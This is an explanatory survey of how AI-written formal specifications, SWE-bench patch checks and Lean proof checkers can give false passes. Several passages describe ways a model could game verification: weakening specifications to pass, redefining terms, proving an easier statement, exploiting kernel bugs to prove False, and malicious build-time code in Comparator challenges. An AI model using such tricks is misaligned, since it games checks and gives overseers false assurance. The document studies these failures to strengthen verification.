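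Someone will usually notice when a correct program fails. The mistakes that let a wrong program pass are more dangerous.

In one of the tasks that Agarwal and colleagues used, a program has to split the whole numbers from *l* to *r* into pairs whose greatest common divisor is 1. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a postcondition that required only that the two numbers in each pair are not both even. This is necessary but not sufficient, since 3 and 6 aren't both even but are both divisible by 3. A program that pairs the smallest number with the largest, the second smallest with the second largest, and so on would satisfy this postcondition on every input, because the task guarantees that *r* − *l* is odd, so each pair has one odd and one even number. A verifier could therefore prove the program "correct", even though it wrongly pairs 3 with 6 when given the numbers from 3 to 6.

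*Spec-Harness* (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a precondition that excludes real inputs. A Java method swaps the case of a letter and returns any other character unchanged. A model's precondition for this method allowed only characters from "A" to "z" in the computer's character order. This leaves out "+" and "~", so a proof would not cover them.

In the extreme case, the precondition rejects every valid input. The specification is then easy to verify because its postcondition doesn't apply to any input that the program will receive. Houdini, an older tool, proposes conditions from templates and removes those that the verifier disproves. Of its verified specifications that had a postcondition, 91% had a precondition that rejected every valid input.

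A specification can also leave out part of the task. Another task is to choose four sticks that form a rectangle and minimize the squared perimeter divided by the area. GPT-5.3-Codex's postcondition required that the sticks form a rectangle, but not that this ratio be minimal. Misu and colleagues found that 22.7% of 14,936 verified Java specifications had no postcondition.

### Comparing with a reference specification

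If an expert has already written a specification, a proof can show whether a new one is equivalent to it. CLEVER, the set of 161 Lean tasks, accepts a generated specification only if it is proved equivalent to the expert's reference. Sosso and colleagues audited CLEVER by having three agents write specifications and try to prove them equivalent to the references. When a proof was impossible, the agent had to explain whether the reference was wrong, its own specification was wrong, or both were defensible readings of the task.

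The CLEVER team reviewed and accepted all the audit's findings, including the 80 faulty references. In 13 other tasks, the description allowed a reasonable reading that differed from the reference. The strongest agent, Claude Code with Opus 4.6, judged its own specification defensible for 159 tasks, and the researchers inspected that assessment. The agent could prove its specification equivalent to the reference for only 67 tasks.

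Most of the faulty references, 48 of the 80, contained slips in writing Lean. In 15 of these, the author had written "P and Q" instead of "if P then Q". For example, no program can satisfy "the list is not empty and the result is its largest element" when given an empty list, but a program can satisfy "if the list is not empty, the result is its largest element".

Mistakes like this can also make the equivalence proof meaningless. In CLEVER, two specifications are equivalent if exactly the same programs meet each one on all inputs. If each specification is impossible to satisfy on some input, no program meets either, so the two count as equivalent whatever else they require. Sosso and colleagues found two such proofs.

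Trying to write a program and prove it correct exposed only about half of the faulty reference specifications. Claude Code produced verified programs for 34 of the others, so an agent's success in proving its program correct is weak evidence that the specification is right.

### Running the specification on good and bad cases

Without a trusted reference, one can run the specification on cases whose correct verdict is known. Agarwal and colleagues did this for 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site. An agent reads a problem in English and writes a precondition and a postcondition for Verus. The evaluator checks whether the precondition accepts valid inputs and rejects invalid ones, and whether the postcondition accepts correct outputs and rejects wrong ones. Verus specifications don't normally run, so the researchers extended a feature that compiles them into ordinary code.

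The good cases come partly from the contest's official tests. The bad ones come mainly from "hacks", inputs that contestants design to break one another's solutions. When a hack succeeds, the input and the solution's wrong answer become a case that the postcondition must reject. Two hacks exposed the mistake about common divisors because the hacked programs returned the pair (3, 6).

In May 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote specifications that passed every case for 78% of the problems, compared with 58% for GPT-5.3-Codex and 51% for Claude Opus 4.6. Newer models have since replaced all three. If the cases had included only valid inputs and correct outputs, GPT-5.3-Codex would have scored 77%, so about a quarter of its specifications that passed those cases also accepted an invalid input or an incorrect output.

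These failures often had little to do with the difficulty of the problem itself. The researchers looked at 187 problems for which GPT-5.3-Codex had written a wrong specification and every input had a single right answer. The same model wrote a Python program that passed the tests for 153 of them.

This method has the same limits as testing a program. If no case had included a pair such as (3, 6), "not both even" would have passed. Test cases for contest problems can draw on years of other people's mistakes, which are rarely available for a new task.

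### Altering correct outputs and programs

When nobody has collected wrong outputs, a tool can make some by changing correct ones. Lahiri describes a Dafny specification for finding the common elements of two lists. Expert reviewers had labelled the specification "strong", and it required every element of the result to be in both lists, with no repeats. An automated check with altered outputs showed that it also accepted results that were missing elements, including the empty list.

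FormalBench, a set of Java tasks, uses mutation testing instead. It measures how often verification fails after a small change to a correct program. For the method that swaps the case of a letter, the faulty specification scored 0.36, an empty one 0.09 and an exact one 0.94. The exact specification can't reach 1 because two of the 33 altered programs behave just like the original.

Verification can also fail for reasons unrelated to the change. In a sample of 55 specifications, Misu and colleagues found that only 27% of the detections were cases where the altered program failed the postcondition check. The rest were timeouts or other verification errors.

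The Spec-Harness tool replaces the program with a fixed input and output. A case counts only if the verifier can prove either that the specification accepts this pair or that it rejects it. Separate scores for the precondition and the postcondition show which one to change and whether to tighten or loosen it.

When the researchers applied Spec-Harness to 14,934 specifications that a verifier had already accepted, only 36% accepted at least three quarters of the correct outputs and rejected at least three quarters of the altered ones. Coding agents did better when they could see the scores while working. On tests the agents had not seen, the share of tasks on which OpenAI's Codex met this standard rose from 60% to 75% in one benchmark and from 25% to 41% in another. But stronger claims are harder to prove. On the second benchmark, the share of tasks for which Claude Code submitted a specification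 that the verifier accepted fell from 68% to 45% when it could see the scores.

The altered outputs are simple, so a specification can reject them all and still be too weak. Suppose a program should return *x*², and the correct output for 4 is 16. Spec-Harness would try 14, 15, 17, 18 and 0. The postcondition "the result is a positive square number" rejects all five but accepts 25. Two experienced Java programmers also judged whether 100 specifications were adequate, and their verdict matched the tool's standard for 67.

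Spec-Harness gets its correct outputs by running a reference program. If that program is wrong, a specification can score well by describing the wrong behaviour.

### When the specification follows the code

A model that sees the program while writing the specification may describe what the program does instead of what the user requested. The program would then pass verification even if it was wrong. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 1,403 human-written C programs for contest problems, 903 of which gave wrong answers. Three models received the problem and a program, with no hint about whether the program was right.

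A good specification should make a wrong program fail verification. For each model, only about a quarter of the wrong programs received a specification that did this and also matched the problem on the researchers' tests. Many of the other specifications had syntax errors, misstated the problem or were too complex to classify. Across the three models, 185 wrong programs passed verification, 111 because the specification followed the program's wrong behaviour and 74 because it was too weak to exclude that behaviour. These labels are approximate, because the automatic classification agreed only moderately with human judgment. The models ran with their reasoning mode off, so current agents may do better.

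Correct programs passed verification more often when the model wrote the specification from the code alone (23%) than when it also saw the problem (18%). One problem defines a shape that grows step by step and asks for its number of cells, which the program calculates as 2*n*(*n* − 1) + 1. When GPT-5.5 saw the problem, it wrote a step-by-step definition, and the verifier couldn't prove that the formula agreed with it. When it saw only the code, it copied the formula into the postcondition. The proof then succeeded immediately, but it shows only that the program returns the result of its own formula. Choosing specifications by their verification rate can therefore favour the less useful one.

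Wang and colleagues had the model work out the conditions from the problem alone before showing it the code. This raised the number of successes on wrong programs only from 676 to 680 out of 2,709. Repeated revision raised the number to 799, but GPT-5.5 did slightly worse with revision than without it.

In that experiment, the model could still change the conditions after seeing the code. A stricter arrangement would fix the precondition and postcondition first, and let the agent that sees the code add only loop invariants and other proof steps. The verifier checks those steps, so a bad one can make the proof fail but can't weaken the claim.

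### Translating the specification back into English

The easiest check is to ask a model whether the specification matches the request. Agarwal and colleagues had GPT-5.3-Codex judge its own specifications this way, and it approved 49 of the 191 that their tests had shown to be wrong.

Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026) argue that reading the request biases a model that judges the specification. After reading "sort a list", the model is more likely to interpret the specification as describing sorting. Their tool, claimcheck, therefore uses two models. The first receives only the specification and describes it in English. The second receives only that description and the request, and compares them. In one example, where the request was to remove the first element of an array, the first model described the result as containing "all elements except the last one", and the second flagged the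 mismatch.

The researchers tested claimcheck on 3,234 labelled pairs of a request and a specification, written in Dafny or in one of the proof assistants Lean, Isabelle and Rocq. The request and specification matched in 1,854 pairs, and in the rest one side contained a deliberate error. More than half of the matching specifications had been rewritten without changing their meaning, so a judge couldn't score well just by detecting edits. All 182 faulty Dafny pairs still passed verification.

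The score in the table is the average of two percentages, the share of matching pairs that the judge accepted and the share of faulty pairs that it rejected:

| Method | Lean | Isabelle | Rocq | Dafny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model sees both texts | 79.7 | 81.5 | 79.6 | 84.0 |
| The same, with a list of harmless rewrites and common errors | 83.2 | 85.3 | 83.0 | 88.9 |
| claimcheck | 87.9 | 91.3 | 88.0 | 93.1 |

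Most of the improvement comes from accepting more of the matching pairs. Catching the faulty pairs matters more for a guarantee. Compared with the single model that had the list, claimcheck caught more of them in Dafny (94.5% versus 92.3%) but fewer in Lean (88.4% versus 95.9%).

Hiding the request from the first model helps, as the share of faulty pairs that the tool caught fell by 6 to 9 points when that model was given it. But the extra step may be unnecessary with a stronger judge. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored between 91 and 95 in a single call, and with the list it came within a point of a version of claimcheck that used the same judge.

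The specifications were all short, and the deliberate errors were often easy to spot. In Isabelle and Rocq, most of the faulty specifications were the opposite of the correct statement. A translation can also hide an ambiguity in the request, such as the two meanings of "remove duplicates".

Amster and colleagues also mention a check that needs no judge. AlphaVerus, a system that generates verified code, tries to satisfy the specification with a trivial program. If such a program satisfies it, the specification is too weak. The check matters because a model rewarded for verified code can learn to weaken its specifications.

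### Writing the specification more than once

Another approach is to formalize the request several times and check whether the results agree. This works poorly if the attempts share the same mistake. One model wrote 30 specifications for the task of finding the last position where a list steps down. Of these, 8 had the same mistake and only 5 were correct, so a vote would have chosen an incorrect specification.

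Dai and colleagues try to prevent this by making the model write in two formal languages. For each task, they collect sample specifications, cut them into fragments in two ways, and use each set of fragments as the vocabulary of a small language. Each language can express every sample, but the same statement has a different structure in each. The model formalizes the request separately in both, and the method accepts a specification only if a solver proves that the two versions are equivalent.

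According to tests, 50% to 81% of the specifications the method accepted were correct, depending on the model and the benchmark, compared with 28% to 70% for voting. The method accepted a specification for only 30% of the tasks in one benchmark and 9% in the other, whereas voting accepted one for 73% and 49%. But the samples included a correct specification for only 39% and 13% of the tasks, so voting must have accepted many wrong ones.

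Shared mistakes remained common. When two specifications were both wrong, the chance that they were wrong in the same way fell only from 25% to 22% on the first benchmark, and from 10% to 6% on the second. A proof that two versions agree is therefore useful evidence that they are correct, but far from a guarantee.

Disagreement between specifications can also be useful, because it can reveal cases the task description leaves open. One task is to check whether a word, or any rotation of it, appears inside another word, and the description doesn't cover the case where the first word is empty. In one language, 8 of 10 specifications required the answer "false" for this case, while all 10 in the other language required "true". Neither answer is a mistake, and only the user can choose between them.

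### Asking the user about examples

Most users can't read a formal specification but can judge an example. TiCoder, which Lahiri helped develop, generates several candidate programs and looks for inputs on which their outputs differ. It shows the user one of these cases and asks whether the output is right. For the request "find the shared elements from two lists", it might ask whether [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. A user who answers "no" rules out every program that keeps the repeats.

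In one study, 15 professional developers judged AI-written code correctly 84% of the time with TiCoder and 40% without it. The study was small and used short benchmark problems.

The questions depend on the candidates. If every candidate treats "not both even" as good enough, they may all return the same pairs, and the user is never asked about (3, 6). Generating enough different candidates also takes a lot of computation for larger programs. Users can make mistakes, or may not have decided what they want in an unusual case.

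### How much better tools can help

Lahiri is optimistic that better tools and well-chosen questions can close much of the gap between requests and specifications. Even an incomplete specification can be useful. Postconditions written by language models caught one in eight of a collection of real bugs in large Java projects, including some that an older tool had missed. For 486 of the 581 problems, at least one of the three strongest models Agarwal and colleagues tested wrote a specification that passed every test, so even these models, which are now out of date, could together handle most of the problems.

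The less hopeful view is that the user remains the only authority on what was meant and will always have to make some decisions. In the task about common divisors, the request was clear and the specification was wrong, so a better model or better tests could catch the mistake. In the task about the empty word, the request was incomplete. A better model might notice this sooner, but it couldn't work out the answer unless the user had revealed it elsewhere. It therefore makes sense to automate the search for mistakes of the first kind and save the user's time for questions the request leaves open.

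Changes to existing software leave more of these questions open. Someone who asks for a bug fix usually wants everything else to keep working but doesn't say so. Lahiri lists this as an unsolved problem, because the specification has to combine the requested change with whatever the existing code, tests and specifications show about the behaviour people rely on.

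## Applying the method to real software issues

A bug report for a large program is usually a few paragraphs, not a specification, and the code to be fixed has no specification either. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark for coding agents, contains 500 such reports from real projects. Several groups have rechecked the fixes it accepts, and one has tried to replace its tests with proofs.

### How SWE-bench Verified judges a fix

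Each task starts from an *issue*, a bug report or request posted on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. The issues come from 12 open-source Python projects whose developers have already resolved them. An agent receives the issue's text and the project's code from before the fix, then submits a *patch*, a set of changes to the code. It does not see the tests used to judge its patch or the *reference patch*, the developers' own fix.

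OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes two kinds of hidden test. Some fail on the old code and should pass once a patch resolves the issue. Others pass before and after the fix, and check whether the patch has broken other parts of the program. In *SWE-PROOF*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) count a median of 50 tests per task that check for such damage but only one that checks the fix.

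OpenAI built the benchmark in 2024 from an older, larger one. Software engineers reviewed 1,699 tasks, with three assigned to each, and OpenAI kept 500. The engineers looked mainly for tests and descriptions that would make correct work fail, so the review did less to remove tests that accept wrong work.

### Passing patches that behave differently

Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, rechecked 877 passing patches from three agents. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developers changed when they fixed the issue. When the researchers ran all of each project's tests, 68 of the patches (7.8%) failed. This weakness is easy to remove because the tests already exist.

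The researchers then built PatchDiff, a tool that prompts a language model for tests on which the agent's patch and the reference patch give different results. It found such tests for 260 of the 877 patches, or 29.6%.

Some of these differences are plainly errors. In SymPy, an algebra library, a bug made the program wrongly report imaginary coordinates when a user created an ordinary point in a certain mode. The reference patch corrects the check for imaginary coordinates. One agent's patch turns the check off in that mode, which stops the false reports but also lets through coordinates that really are imaginary.

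Other differences may not matter. Another SymPy issue concerned the text that the library generates for a Python tuple, a fixed list in brackets. A one-element tuple needs a comma after its element. An agent's patch added the comma only to one-element tuples, while the reference patch also added it to longer ones. Python reads (1, 2) and (1, 2,) as the same pair, but a test that compares the text will report a difference.

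Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of the 260 patches by hand. They judged 22 wrong and 4 right, and could not decide about the other 51. Extrapolating from the 22 they judged wrong, they estimate that 11% of all passing patches are wrong. If every undecided patch were wrong too, the same calculation would give about 31%. The uncertainty comes mostly from not knowing what counts as correct, so a larger sample would do little to reduce it.

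In *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair*, Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) therefore recommend reporting differences in behaviour separately from judged errors and keeping undecided cases in the results. They also decline to pool error rates from studies of different sets of patches.

### Writing stronger tests

A larger study started from 11,041 passing patches by the 30 highest-ranked agents on the benchmark's public leaderboard at the end of 2025. UTBoost, an earlier tool, uses a language model to write additional tests, which rejected 105 of the patches. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used a more aggressive method. A language model writes plausible but wrong versions of the reference patch. Whenever one passes the existing tests, the model writes a new test to reject it.

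The new tests rejected 2,184 patches, or 20%, and the highest-ranked agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. The wrong versions strengthened the tests much more than code coverage did. The first batch of generated tests newly rejected at least one patch in 190 of the 500 tasks. Tests aimed at lines this batch had missed raised the number to 198, and tests aimed at the wrong versions raised it to 251.

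Stronger tests can also be too strict. Yu and colleagues inspected the new tests by hand and found that the tests for 53 tasks required an incidental feature of the reference patch. They corrected these tests before counting the 2,184 rejections. Without those 53 tasks, the tests reject 1,683 patches, or 15%.

Some of the remaining rejections are debatable. One new test gives Django, a framework for building websites, a database password that isn't text. The reference patch converts it to text, but 25 patches that had passed the original tests don't. Those patches are at fault only if users are allowed to set a number as the password, and the researchers don't mention whether they are in their summary of the issue.

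### What maintainers would accept

A patch can behave correctly and still be unacceptable to a project's maintainers, who decide which changes enter it. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches for issues in three projects, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each patch.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the reference patches, all of which the projects had accepted in the past. They would have accepted only 68% of them, so METR measured the agents against that 68% rather than 100%. Even with this adjustment, the maintainers would have turned down about half of the AI patches that passed the tests.

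Some rejected patches didn't fix the issue or broke other code. Others worked, but the code was verbose or ignored the project's conventions. A patch of the second kind is a true completion if the goal is to remove the bug, and a false pass if the goal is a change the project can adopt. Anyone who quotes an error rate for passing patches has to say which goal it refers to.

The result does not show the most that agents can do. The agents had no chance to revise their work after a review, as a human contributor would, and METR expects better instructions would remove many of the problems. The newest model in the study, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, is now well out of date.

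### Tests that reject correct patches

The hidden tests also produce false fails, despite the review in 2024. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task. They found serious faults in the tests or the description of 82 tasks, which is 59.4% of those audited and 16% of the whole benchmark.

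For one issue in Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`. The issue never mentions that name, so a correct patch that uses a different name fails. In another task, the developers fixed three bugs in one SymPy function at once, and the tests check all three, but the agent receives a description of only one.

So passing these tests is neither sufficient nor strictly necessary for resolving the issue. An agent can also pass an unfair test because it remembers the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one, its reasoning included details from Django's release notes about a parameter that the tests required but the issue didn't explicitly ask for.

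OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has larger tasks. It later withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken. For 9.4% of the tasks, human reviewers most often faulted the tests for checking too little, which could let an incomplete fix pass.

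### Proving that a plotting bug is fixed

In September 2026, Ma and colleagues published SWE-Proof, which contains a formal specification, a program and a proof that the program meets the specification for each of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. It supports three verifiers: Nagini, which checks Python with added conditions; Velvet, which checks a small language embedded in Lean; and Lean itself.

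These tools can't verify a whole Python project, so the fix is written twice, as a short program in the verifier's language and as an ordinary patch. SWE-Proof's central claim is that the patch passes the hidden tests if the program meets its specification, given certain assumptions about the existing functions it calls, and if the patch is equivalent to the program. The proof also covers every other input that the specification allows.

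One issue concerns matplotlib, a library for drawing charts. When a user drew a histogram as a stepped outline, the axis didn't stretch to fit all of it. The old code calculated the outline's bounds from a simplified set of points, which could leave out a point at the edge.

The specification describes the box that the new code must return:

- Every point of the outline lies inside the box.
- Each of the four sides touches at least one point.
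- The result is "no box" exactly when there are no points.

For the points (1, 2), (3, 5) and (4, 1), the only box that satisfies these conditions spans 1 to 4 horizontally and 1 to 5 vertically. If the simplification dropped (3, 5), the old code would return a box that spans only 1 to 2 vertically, which breaks the first condition. Without the second condition, a program could return an enormous box every time and still satisfy the specification.

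The new code gets its points from an existing function that the fix doesn't change. Proving the behavior of that function and everything it calls would take far too much effort. SWE-Proof instead includes an assumption, or *axiom*, that the function returns all the points in order when simplification is turned off.

The program starts with a box around the first point and widens it whenever another point lies outside. The proof of correctness uses the usual loop invariant argument. The invariant is that the box contains all the points visited so far and each side touches one of them. This is true for the first point alone. If a new point lies outside the box, the program moves the nearest sides out to touch it, and the other sides still touch earlier points. After the last point, the invariant is the same as the specification. The axiom is needed to show that the points visited are all the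 points of the outline.

### What the proof leaves open

Lean can confirm that the program meets the specification if the axiom is true. The guarantee depends on three more links that no proof covers:

| Link | What could go wrong in the example | How Ma and colleagues test it |
|---|---|---|
| From the issue to the specification | The specification allows boxes that are too big | Look for wrong programs that the verifier accepts |
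| From the axiom to the existing function | The function drops a point even with simplification off | Run the real function on many inputs |
| From the verified program to the patch | The patch forgets to turn simplification off | Run both on many inputs, and compare them step by step |

To test a specification, the pipeline first checks that the verifier cannot prove the old code meets it. It then uses mutation testing, changing one operation of the correct program at a time. In the example, one altered program might widen the box when a point is *inside* it, and the proof should fail. The verifier only has to reject at least 80% of the altered programs, because some behave just like the original. It accepted only 211 of 25,457 altered programs across SWE-Proof and a version for SWE-bench Pro.

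Language models also test each specification by writing wrong programs that might satisfy it. The verifier then checks each program, so the result doesn't depend on the models' opinions. If the verifier accepts a wrong program, the specification goes back for revision.

One input on which the existing function contradicts an axiom is enough to reject the axiom. To test the last link in the table, the pipeline runs the verified program and the corrected Python code on at least 100,000 generated inputs per issue. The two disagreed in none of the 129.8 million comparisons across the 500 issues. Programs written for Lean and Velvet can't run in this comparison, so an agent first translates them into Python. Ma and colleagues consider this translation the weakest part of the guarantee.

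Even a correct translation can leave out some inputs. The matplotlib specification uses exact fractions, whereas Python programs normally store coordinates as floating-point numbers. Rounding isn't a problem here, because finding the largest coordinate involves none. But floating-point numbers include a special value that means "not a number", which no fraction can represent, so the proof doesn't cover a chart that contains it.

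The link between the issue and the specification is the hardest to test, because the issue may not determine the correct behavior. The agents that wrote the specifications could see the reference patch and the hidden tests. One issue in scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, proposes capping certain thresholds at 1. The developers instead made the first threshold infinite, and both the hidden test and SWE-Proof's specification require this. A proof would show that a patch implements the developers' choice rather than the change proposed in the issue.

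Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their central claim "is not a proof". Its support is a mixture of proofs, tests and attacks that failed.

### How many of Claude Opus 4.8's patches survive

Ma and colleagues gave the 500 issues to Claude Opus 4.8 with different kinds of help. Each range in the table covers the three verifiers:

| What the agent had | Passed the hidden tests | Also passed a further check | The further check |
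|---|---|---|---|
| Only the issue and the code | 85.0% | 58.2% | Search for counterexamples |
| A verifier, with instructions to write its own specification | 83.8–85.6% | 84.0–85.4% | Proof and comparison with the patch |
| The names of the functions and files to change | 88.2% | – | – |
| A verifier and a formal specification | 94.0–96.2% | 93.6–95.0% | Proof and comparison with the patch |
| A specification in structured English | 97.8% | 80.0% | Search for counterexamples |

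In every row except the first, the two percentages come from separate runs of the agent, so the second percentage can be slightly higher.

Given only the issue and the code, the agent wrote patches that passed the tests on 425 issues. A language model then looked for inputs on which each passing patch failed and the reference patch didn't, and a program reran every claimed counterexample. This search ruled out 134 patches and left 291. The 134 are 26.8% of all the issues and 31.5% of the passing patches. The paper describes them as 26.8% of the passing patches, which understates the failure rate.

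The true share of passing patches that are wrong could be higher or lower than 31.5%. Rerunning a counterexample confirms that the two patches behave differently, but not that the difference matters. Ma and colleagues say the search looks for violations of the formal specification, which is a stricter standard than any difference in behavior. But the agents that wrote the specification could see the reference patch, so it may include some of the developers' incidental choices, as the tests for 53 tasks did in SWE-ABS. The search can also miss real faults, which would make the true share higher.

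One of the paper's appendices states that the researchers had not run this search on the unaided agent's patches, but the main results and another table in the appendices report that they had.

### Supplied and self-written specifications

Giving the agent a formal specification raised the share of issues that passed the hidden tests from 85.0% to between 94.0% and 96.2%. Part of this gain came from knowing where to edit, since the names of the functions and files alone raised it to 88.2%. Much of the rest may come from the information in the specification rather than its formal notation. The English version of the specification gave the highest test score of all, even though the agent had no verifier to use with it.

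The supplied specifications could also reveal what the hidden tests required, so Ma and colleagues screened them for details of the fix that weren't in the issue. They had to allow such details for between 11 and 37 issues, depending on the verifier, because no faithful specification could leave them out. The scikit-learn issue about infinity is one of these.

Almost none of the passing patches written with formal specifications failed the further checks, while the English specification lost 17.8 points, but the two groups faced different checks. Patches written with an English specification went through the search for counterexamples. For the formal specifications, the verifier checked the separate program, and three language-model judges decided whether the patch did the same thing as that program. These judges rejected 24 of 4,987 submissions across the experiments that used them. Running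 the same search for counterexamples on both groups would give a fairer comparison.

When the agent had to write its own specification, it did no better on the hidden tests than without one. It almost always proved its program correct against that specification, so the proof requirement excluded very few patches. An agent's proof against its own specification therefore adds little reason to accept a patch that has already passed the tests.

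In a separate experiment, the agent wrote only a specification and a program that satisfied it. Three language-model judges examined each specification, and a majority had to accept it on every point. They accepted 46% of the specifications for Nagini, 60% for Velvet and 61% for Lean. Most of the rejected specifications were correct about the functions they described but left out other behaviour that the issue required. These omissions affected 37% to 52% of all specifications.

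A patch from PatchDiff's sample shows why omissions are dangerous. The issue was a request for a scikit-learn method to accept fractions for one of its settings. The agent corrected some of the relevant code but missed the rest, so certain fractions still caused an error. If the same agent had written a specification, the specification might well have covered only the code the agent had found, and the incomplete patch would then have come with a valid proof.

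The judges could run programs through the verifier, so they didn't rely only on reading. They were unanimous on 82% of the specifications, though judges based on the same model can share a mistake. Better evidence comes from a second audit, in which a stronger model judged 2,000 specifications without seeing the patches or their test results. The accompanying patch failed the hidden tests 22% of the time when the model rejected the specification, compared with 2% when it accepted it. Difficult issues could lead to both bad specifications and bad patches, so this doesn't prove that one causes the other. But it suggests that reviewing an agent's specification is a useful way to decide which patches need more scrutiny.

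### Larger changes

Formal specifications helped much less on the Python part of SWE-bench Pro, where the reference patches change about 146 lines on average, than on SWE-bench Verified, where they change about 14.

For 22 of the 266 issues, the pipeline found no difference between the old and new code that a precondition and postcondition could capture. Most of these patches only rename code or move it to another file, so the program computes the same values as before. The old code would therefore satisfy any specification of those values that the new code satisfies.

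Given only the issue and the code, Claude Opus 4.8 passed the hidden tests 61.2% of the time on the 242 issues for which Ma and colleagues could build everything they needed. After the search for counterexamples, 17.4% remained. The agent's test score fell to about 50% when it wrote its own specification. Supplying a formal specification didn't help either, and the agent scored between 55.8% and 59.9%. Ma and colleagues suggest that these specifications describe the core of a change and draw the agent's attention away from the rest of the work.

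The specification in English raised the test score to 73.1%, perhaps because it could mention requirements that would take a lot of work to formalize. But patches for only 31.4% of the issues passed both the tests and the search for counterexamples in that setting. The faults that OpenAI found in SWE-bench Pro make all these figures harder to interpret, since some correct patches will have failed and some incomplete ones will have passed.

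## Making sure the checker itself can be trusted

The guarantees so far assume that the verifier applies its rules correctly. But a verifier can have bugs like any other program, and a proof counts for little if the verifier that checked it was wrong. In 2026, people found faults in some of the most trusted verifiers, usually with an AI model's help.

### What a proof kernel does

A proof assistant such as Lean contains a lot of code that helps people write proofs, including tactics, which search for steps, and commands that define new notation. A much smaller program, the *kernel*, determines whether a proof is valid. It receives the finished proof in a basic formal language and checks every step.

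In Lean, a proof of "P and Q" is a pair made of a proof of P and a proof of Q. A tactic can use any method to prove "if P and Q, then Q and P", but it has to give the kernel a function that turns each pair (*p*, *q*) into (*q*, *p*). The kernel checks that *q* is a proof of Q and *p* is a proof of P. If a faulty tactic leaves the pair in its original order, the kernel rejects the result. An ordinary bug in a tactic can therefore cause a false fail but not a false pass.

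A single fault in Lean's kernel can make every statement provable. Lean has a statement called False, which should have no proof, and every other statement follows from it in one step. An agent that can get the kernel to accept a proof of False can therefore pass every proof task.

### What else has to be true

When a kernel accepts a proof, the statement should follow from the definitions and axioms that the kernel received. This establishes the requested theorem only if:

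- The agent proved the requested statement and not an easier one with the same name.
- The definitions are unchanged. If an agent redefines "prime" to mean "odd", it is easy to prove that any two primes have an even sum.
- The proof uses no axioms beyond the accepted ones.
- The kernel has no fault that the proof exploits.

The requested statement also has to express what the person meant, which no kernel can check.

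How much of this a user needs to verify depends on where the proof came from. Lean's manual distinguishes honest attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which try to mislead the user or exploit bugs. It classifies unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. According to the manual, it is enough in everyday work to look for the blue check marks that the editor shows beside a theorem the kernel has accepted. But these marks also appear when the theorem relies on an earlier one whose proof is unfinished, because Lean treats the missing proof as an axiom. The next step is therefore to print the axioms the theorem depends on, which should include only Lean's three standard ones.

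*A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin*, from the security company Trail of Bits, shows why the list matters. It presents a very short proof of the theorem with blue check marks beside it. Lean can calculate a result either by its logical rules or by running compiled code, and for one text-handling function the two methods disagreed on an extreme input. This disagreement gave a contradiction, from which the theorem followed. The kernel was not at fault, because accepting a result from compiled code adds an axiom, and that axiom appeared in the list, though a reader who looked only at the check marks would have been misled.

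### How Comparator checks an untrusted proof

Printing the axioms doesn't protect against a malicious proof, because a Lean file can run its own code while Lean builds it. That code could change how Lean interprets the theorem or tamper with other files on the computer.

Lean's developers wrote a tool called Comparator for this situation. The user writes a *challenge* file that states the theorem and leaves out the proof. The agent submits a *solution* file that states the same theorem and proves it. According to the documentation for Lean's *Comparator*, the tool then:

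1. builds each file in a sandbox, where the build can change almost nothing outside the project's own build folder;
2. exports the statements, definitions and proofs from both files as data;
3. checks that the theorem and every definition it uses are the same in both files;
4. checks that the proof uses only the permitted axioms;
5. runs Lean's kernel on the exported solution.

Comparator can also run nanoda, a separate kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. The user then only has to assume that at least one of the two kernels is correct, instead of relying on Lean's kernel alone.

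The checker's result is also reliable only if the challenge file is trustworthy and the user has not already built the solution outside the sandbox, because building it there could have altered the challenge. The sandbox itself must work, and the documentation includes a workaround for one known weakness in it.

Comparator is now itself a completion criterion for AI systems. In Lean Eval, a benchmark for formal mathematics, a problem counts as solved only if Comparator accepts the solution.

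Some challenges ask the agent for a definition as well as a proof, and these can have false passes even if every program works perfectly. Suppose the challenge is to define an answer, "true" or "false", and prove that the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to it. An agent can define the answer as the Riemann hypothesis itself and prove that the hypothesis is equivalent to itself. The proof is valid and the definition has the right type, so Comparator accepts the solution. The documentation therefore requires another reviewer, possibly a person, to check every such solution.

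### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add one when it is odd. For example, starting with 6 gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. In July 2026, two kernels accepted a proof that the conjecture is false.

Shortly before, on 22 July, Lean's developers had released a fix for a different bug, which Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. That bug required malicious code to run in the same process as the kernel, so it didn't affect people who used Comparator (Lean release notes, 2026).

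Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, described what happened next in a postmortem, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. Ramana Kumar produced the "disproof" with AI assistance and published it on 25 July. Lean's kernel and a week-old version of nanoda both accepted it.

On 28 July 2026, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the proof to a small proof of False and reported it. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour later and released it the same day, warning in the release notes that the fault could be exploited even through Comparator.

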